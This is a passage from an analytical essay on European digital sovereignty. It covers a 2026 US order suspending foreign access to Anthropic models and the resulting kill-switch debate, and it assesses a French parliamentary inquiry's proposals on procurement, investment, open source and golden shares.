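Ten weeks after Benhamou testified, the US government used its power on a much larger scale. On 9 June Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals anywhere in the world. *Fable 5 est de retour*, published in the newsletter kodra3, reports that the department invoked national security and export control powers and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

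Storchan (2026) notes in *La Maison-Blanche force Anthropic à couper ses derniers modèles aux étrangers* that the order covered foreigners on American soil, even the foreign developers who worked on the models. American export rules can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Storchan calls the order the first time that the US had treated a frontier model, one of the most capable available, as a strategic technology in this way.

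Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. It could hardly have sorted its customers by nationality in an hour and a half.

Nachez writes in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5* that the stated concern was cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of other models on the market, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not persuade the administration in several phone calls. In *Rattrapé par Washington, Anthropic désactive son modèle Mythos*, cafetech connects this to the bad relations left by the company's dispute with the Pentagon. If Anthropic was right about the risks, that dispute might help explain why the government singled it out, but this is only a guess.

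By early July the government had lifted the restrictions and the models were gradually returning, according to aivancity's *After the global shock, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published details of the vulnerability, the likelihood that someone could exploit it and the safeguards it had added. Foreign customers had lost access for a few weeks and had no say in when they would get it back.

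The next day, leading contenders for the French presidency warned of an "AI war" and called for independence, as Boursorama's *«Guerre de l'IA», «souveraineté»* (2026) reported. European leaders united in calling for their own frontier models, according to Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. Mathilde Velliet, who wrote the Ifri study, told Bloomberg that the decision "materializes a risk that had been on everyone's mind outside of the US", as quoted on Ifri's *US technology policy* page.

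Benhamou's piece in Atlantico followed on 30 June, with an introduction that repeated his call for industrial champions.

### A kill switch or a security measure

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, regarded the suspension as an actual use of a kill switch, which it defines as the immediate, controlled remote suspension of all or part of a digital service. That definition doesn't depend on motive, and the 12 June suspension clearly meets it.

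Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair on the regulation of AI at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagreed. In *The Anthropic episode*, he allows that the order may have been a legitimate response to a cybersecurity risk, or a misguided or disproportionate one, but argues that it was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally.

They disagree less than it first seems. The Council itself links the order to the American race with China. It thinks Washington wanted to stop Chinese developers from copying the models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It also thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, is unlikely. An EU insider quoted in *How Europe is fighting for digital sovereignty* went further and called the kill-switch scenario "somewhat cartoonish", though the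 article adds that the dependence is real.

I think Christakis is right about the target of the Anthropic order, which applied to every foreigner, not to Europeans in particular. There is no sign that Washington asked the EU for anything in return for lifting it, and a threat can only change European enforcement if Europeans know what they must do to avoid it. Trump's August 2025 threat to restrict chip exports came with such a condition and is closer to what Benhamou described than the order was.

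But Christakis's point is of limited comfort to a European hospital or bank, which would lose the service even if the dispute were about China. Benhamou told the inquiry in April that the risk was "not hypothetical", and the events of June made that much easier to believe.

It was also a fairly mild test of European dependence. The two models were three days old, so few organisations could have built much around them, and rival models stayed available. Losing Microsoft's email or Amazon's servers for three weeks would do far more damage, both to Europe and to the two companies, whose European customers would have good reason to leave. That risk to the companies is probably the best protection Europe currently has.

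## What he wants Europe to build, and the objections

Benhamou's proposals follow from his belief that European law fails without European companies to support it. He made this point to the April inquiry by citing Stalin's question about how many divisions the pope had. He thinks regulation would be "offensive" rather than defensive if it helped European firms grow, and that competition from those firms would be the only real sanction on American ones.

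Competitors could plausibly help in two ways. Customers who can move elsewhere have less to fear from a kill switch, and a company that can lose customers has more reason to obey the law. Several medium-sized suppliers, or software that anyone may run, could have the same effects, so neither requires a European Google.

Brazil is an awkward case for his premise because it made X comply with its courts without having a social media giant of its own. Chatelain (2026) recounts in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* that a Supreme Court judge blocked X across the country in August 2024, after the company defied court orders and closed its Brazilian office. Within six weeks X had complied and paid 28.6 million reais (about €4.8 million) in fines. But the United States later put a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and cited free speech among its reasons,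 so Benhamou's fear of retaliation is reasonable.

### A "schizophrenic" state

Benhamou once told a minister's advisers that the government's record on digital sovereignty was "mixed". One replied that it was "schizophrenic", and Benhamou adopted the word. He complains that the French state preaches sovereignty but picks American suppliers for its most sensitive work. He gave three main examples, and by July 2026 two of them were changing.

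The DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, has used Palantir's software since 2015, and Palantir announced a three-year renewal in December 2025. On 16 June 2026, four days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the prime minister announced that the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir. The cut-off probably hastened a decision already in preparation, since a government can hardly choose a new intelligence system in four days. Chatelain still complains that it took an international scandal to end the partnership. The DGSI must still move its work to the new software.

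The health ministry put the Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud without a tender. According to Cyrielle Chatelain's summary of the inquiry's findings, the Hub began moving to a French provider in February 2026, two months before Benhamou testified. He did not mention the move.

**Education.** In 2025 the education ministry renewed its agreement with Microsoft for four years, for up to €152 million. The contract, still in force in July 2026, covers almost a million computers and servers in the ministry, research bodies and universities, while local authorities equip the schools. In February 2026 the minister reminded regional education chiefs that schools may not use online office suites from non-European publishers. The ministry therefore keeps Microsoft's software on its own machines but bars the company's online suite from classrooms, which fits Benhamou's word.

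Office software is another example, though Benhamou does not cite it. In 2023 the state awarded €23 million to three French consortia to build alternatives to Microsoft's and Google's suites. Meanwhile, the state's digital directorate, Dinum, developed a rival called LaSuite, and the French publishers complained that the state was taking the market it had paid them to enter.

Other evidence from the inquiry suggests that "schizophrenic" is too sweeping. French suppliers provide 69% of the applications whose failure could threaten public order or lives. The gendarmerie has moved almost entirely to open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse, and fewer than 2% of its workstations have Microsoft Office. Chatelain found that ministries with the fewest engineers of their own tend to depend most on American products. A shortage of skills explains this pattern better than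 hypocrisy does, and new European suppliers alone would not fix that shortage.

### Public purchasing

Benhamou wants a Buy European Act, which would have public bodies favour European suppliers. At present they mostly can't, because a 1994 World Trade Organization agreement requires French public buyers to treat bidders from other signatory countries as well as they treat European ones. The United States has signed it, but China and India have not. Europe would have to change its own procurement rules and then either renegotiate the agreement or rely on its exceptions.

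Defence and security contracts are already an exception. French law reserves them for European firms unless the buyer decides otherwise, so the state probably needed no new law to refuse Palantir.

To show that Europe is unusually open, Benhamou cited the Draghi report, which puts trade at more than 50% of GDP in the EU, 37% in China and 27% in the United States. These figures measure overall trade, not access to public contracts. Maya Noël, who runs the start-up association France Digitale, gave the inquiry a more relevant comparison. She said about 80% of European public procurement is open to foreign firms, against about 30% in the United States.

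He also wants to reserve a share of public contracts for small firms, as the United States does under its Small Business Act of 1953. He believed that 27% of US federal purchasing went to such firms but said that someone should check. The US Small Business Administration has recently put the share between 26% and 29%, so his figure is about right for actual purchasing, but it is higher than the legal minimum, which is 23% according to Chatelain. The EU has had a "Small Business Act" since 2008, but it contains principles and no quota. The United States also negotiated an exemption from the WTO agreement for its reserved contracts, and Europe did not.

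Benhamou said that a euro of public purchasing is worth as much to a company as seven euros of subsidy. He gave no source, and the ratio is better read as a slogan than an estimate. The basic idea is sound enough, since a contract brings a young company revenue and a customer it can point to when selling to others.

His claim that reserving contracts would cost almost nothing is doubtful. Henri Verdier, a former head of the state's digital directorate, told the inquiry that Tchap, the messaging service the state built for its officials, costs 11 cents per official per year. The best private offer in his time was €20. Favouring small companies can mean paying more, at least at first.

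A quota would also not speed up public purchasing. French start-ups wait an average of 32 weeks between first contacting a public body and signing a contract, and 46 weeks for the first payment. A young company can run out of cash in that time.

### Borrowing and mergers

The most expensive proposal is joint borrowing by the 27 EU members to invest in technology. Benhamou told the inquiry that Draghi had recommended €800 billion a year for ten years, and he compared this with the EU's post-Covid recovery plan, which totaled €750 billion.

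That misdescribes the Draghi report in several ways. Draghi put Europe's extra investment needs at €750 billion to €800 billion a year, but that was for 2025 to 2030 and covered energy, transport, defence and innovation as well as digital technology, which accounted for about €150 billion. Draghi did support more common debt, but the total includes private money, which has historically made up about four-fifths of productive investment in Europe. If that ratio held for digital technology, governments would need to find roughly €30 billion a year, which is still a lot of money but a far more realistic request than €800 billion.

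Benhamou acknowledged that the German chancellor opposed new common debt, though he said the head of Germany's central bank had come to support it. He also wants a single European capital market, because Europe lacks large investors of its own. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, has American shareholders, and he worries that their agreement with the company could allow it to relocate.

He wants merger regulators to consider how much innovation Europe loses when its firms stay small, as well as whether prices might rise. French ministries gave the inquiry some support for this view, praising the technical quality of small French suppliers but doubting that they could handle very large projects. The Paris public hospitals, for example, gave Silbo, a young company from Nantes, a contract for bed-management software, then had trouble rolling it out across such a large organisation.

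But a company big enough for the Paris hospitals can still be far smaller than Microsoft. Mergers also don't remove the national differences that slow European firms down. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the inquiry that he had opened separate entities in about ten European countries, each with its own labour law and rules on stock options. Common European rules might therefore do more for growth than a looser merger policy.

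### Priority sectors and addictive platforms

Benhamou criticised an earlier French plan that backed 34 industries, saying, "When you choose 34, you choose none." His own list is shorter but still broad, including health, energy, the environment, financial technology and transport, as well as AI, robotics, energy technology and encryption. He did not rank them or say what Europe should give up.

His best case is for health, where he argued that Europe could build digital services around its public health insurance, which American companies have little reason to do. During the Covid pandemic, Palantir offered its services free to the Paris public hospitals, which refused, while Britain's National Health Service accepted a similar offer. He made a comparable argument for sustainable technology, where the United States has cut research. In both fields, Europe would be pursuing different aims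 and wouldn't need to copy a product that Americans already sell.

He also wants the law to change the business model of social networks that depend on advertising and try to keep users hooked. He suggested bans for minors, group lawsuits backed by public authorities, and the forced separation of TikTok from its Chinese owner. He did not say which design features or forms of advertising the law should prohibit.

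This proposal is hard to reconcile with his premise. If European law cannot bind American companies until Europe has rivals to them, a law against their main source of income should fail too. The proposal makes more sense as a condition for future European platforms, which would otherwise have good reason to adopt the same business model.

### The objections of Chatelain and Bonnet

Chatelain doubted that Europe could build a giant without reproducing the American ones. Witnesses had told her that these companies earn their returns by locking customers in, raising prices and exploiting data. A European company seeking a similar valuation would need huge investments, and its investors would expect similar returns. She gave the example of Total, a global oil company that is French, but said the public had "absolutely no hold" over it while prices soared.

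In the Assemblée nationale transcript, Benhamou replies that Europe could contain its own giants because no hostile government would back them. This addresses the worry about foreign pressure. Washington could not order a wholly European supplier to cut off a French judge, though the supplier might still comply with US sanctions to protect its American business, as some European banks have done. His reply doesn't address the worry about lock-in, because a hospital that can't leave its software supplier pays the higher price even if the supplier is European.

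European champions also have governments behind them, and the country that created a champion may find it hardest to contain. In late 2023, after lobbying by Mistral and others, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in the AI Act for general-purpose models. They wanted to protect their own companies, not to weaken Europe, but the effect on EU rules was similar.

Benhamou did not respond to the example of Total. He instead cited Airbus and the French nuclear industry as successes of state support. These examples show that governments can build large companies, but they don't show that governments can control those companies afterwards.

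Chatelain also asked how he would persuade customers to leave American products that they know and find easy to use. He replied that technology cycles are getting shorter and that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology, so no market is closed for good. His argument is fair for new markets but doesn't much help a ministry that has twenty years of files in Microsoft's formats.

Nicolas Bonnet, a Green deputy, questioned the American model itself. He suggested that Europe develop alternatives based on open-source software, which might inspire countries outside the existing blocs. Benhamou saw no contradiction, saying that open source is also an industry, that companies can profit well from it, and that Google had built its success with Android on free software.

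The reply shows that open source can be profitable, which Bonnet had not denied. Android is also a poor example, because its core code is open but Google used its control of the app store and other services to protect its search engine. The European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for this in 2018. Open code did not stop Google from dominating the market, so the reply did not answer Bonnet's question about which model Europe should choose.

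When the inquiry discussed its draft report in July, the deputy Vincent Thiébaut warned that open source guarantees neither sovereignty nor autonomy. Users still depend on whoever maintains the software, and he put the cost of outside help at €600 a day or more. Bonnet accepted that open source and sovereignty are different things but argued that shared code reduces dependence, because a customer can hire someone else to repair it. That is an advantage over a closed product, provided the customer can find someone with the skills.

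### The inquiry's alternative

The inquiry adopted its report on 8 July 2026, after hearing 112 people. Chatelain's 29 proposals include a Buy European Act, and her test for what counts as European is stricter than Benhamou's. Besides a European headquarters, she wants European shareholders, a substantial European workforce and most of the value added in Europe.

But she rejects his hope for European giants and quotes Verdier's warning that it is not enough "to change the nationality of the tyrant". Her main proposal is to make open source compulsory in state software purchasing from 2030. A foundation would maintain the shared code, and small firms would receive a tax credit for adopting it. Chatelain estimates that public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on non-European software and could already replace €1 billion of it.

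She still accepts that the state will depend on a few French companies, but she proposes safeguards, which Benhamou's answer about Total lacked. She wants the state to hold "golden shares" in Mistral and ChapsVision, which would let it block certain changes of ownership or sales of strategic assets, even with a small stake. She would also make companies that sell themselves to non-European buyers repay start-up aid and research tax credits. The deputy Virginie Duby-Muller found the repayment rule too punitive and preferred to help companies grow in France.

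Parliament would first have to change the law on golden shares, which excludes companies founded after 2017. The public investment bank, Bpifrance, would also need to own 5% of Mistral, and it holds only 2%. A golden share would keep a company French, but it wouldn't make the company treat its customers well. Chatelain relies on open standards for that, since they make it easier for customers to leave.

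### The Commission's package and the chances of catching up

The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package on 3 June 2026. It includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed regulation that is Chatelain's main hope for EU-wide sovereignty requirements in cloud services. She wants it to match SecNumCloud, the French security standard that requires protection from non-European law, and to make public bodies use services with that protection for sensitive work. She also wants negotiators to extend European preference to software.

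The package moves towards what Benhamou asked for, but it was still a proposal in July 2026, when negotiations were only beginning. Member states disagree about how far to favour European suppliers. An earlier plan for a European cloud certificate lost its protection from foreign law, and Cyrielle Chatelain thinks American pressure very probably contributed. If she is right, the episode supports Benhamou's account of how Washington weakens European rules, and the same could happen again.

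A Buy European Act for public bodies would also not cover purchases by European companies, which spend about €264 billion a year on American software and cloud services.

Whether Europe can catch up depends on the sector. Draghi, on whom Benhamou relies heavily, thought it was too late to build systematic challengers to the big American cloud companies, because the investment would be too large and Europe had better prospects elsewhere. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told the inquiry that the Americans' monopolies and decades of accumulated advantage explain Europe's position better than overregulation or a lack of capital. More borrowing would not quickly remove that advantage.

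Benhamou's case is much stronger for companies big enough to supply a hospital or a ministry than for the European giants he hopes to see beside Google and Amazon. Cyrielle Chatelain reports that operators of critical infrastructure already run sensitive work on European clouds, often at no greater cost. Draghi also wanted Europe to keep an industry that could meet this demand.
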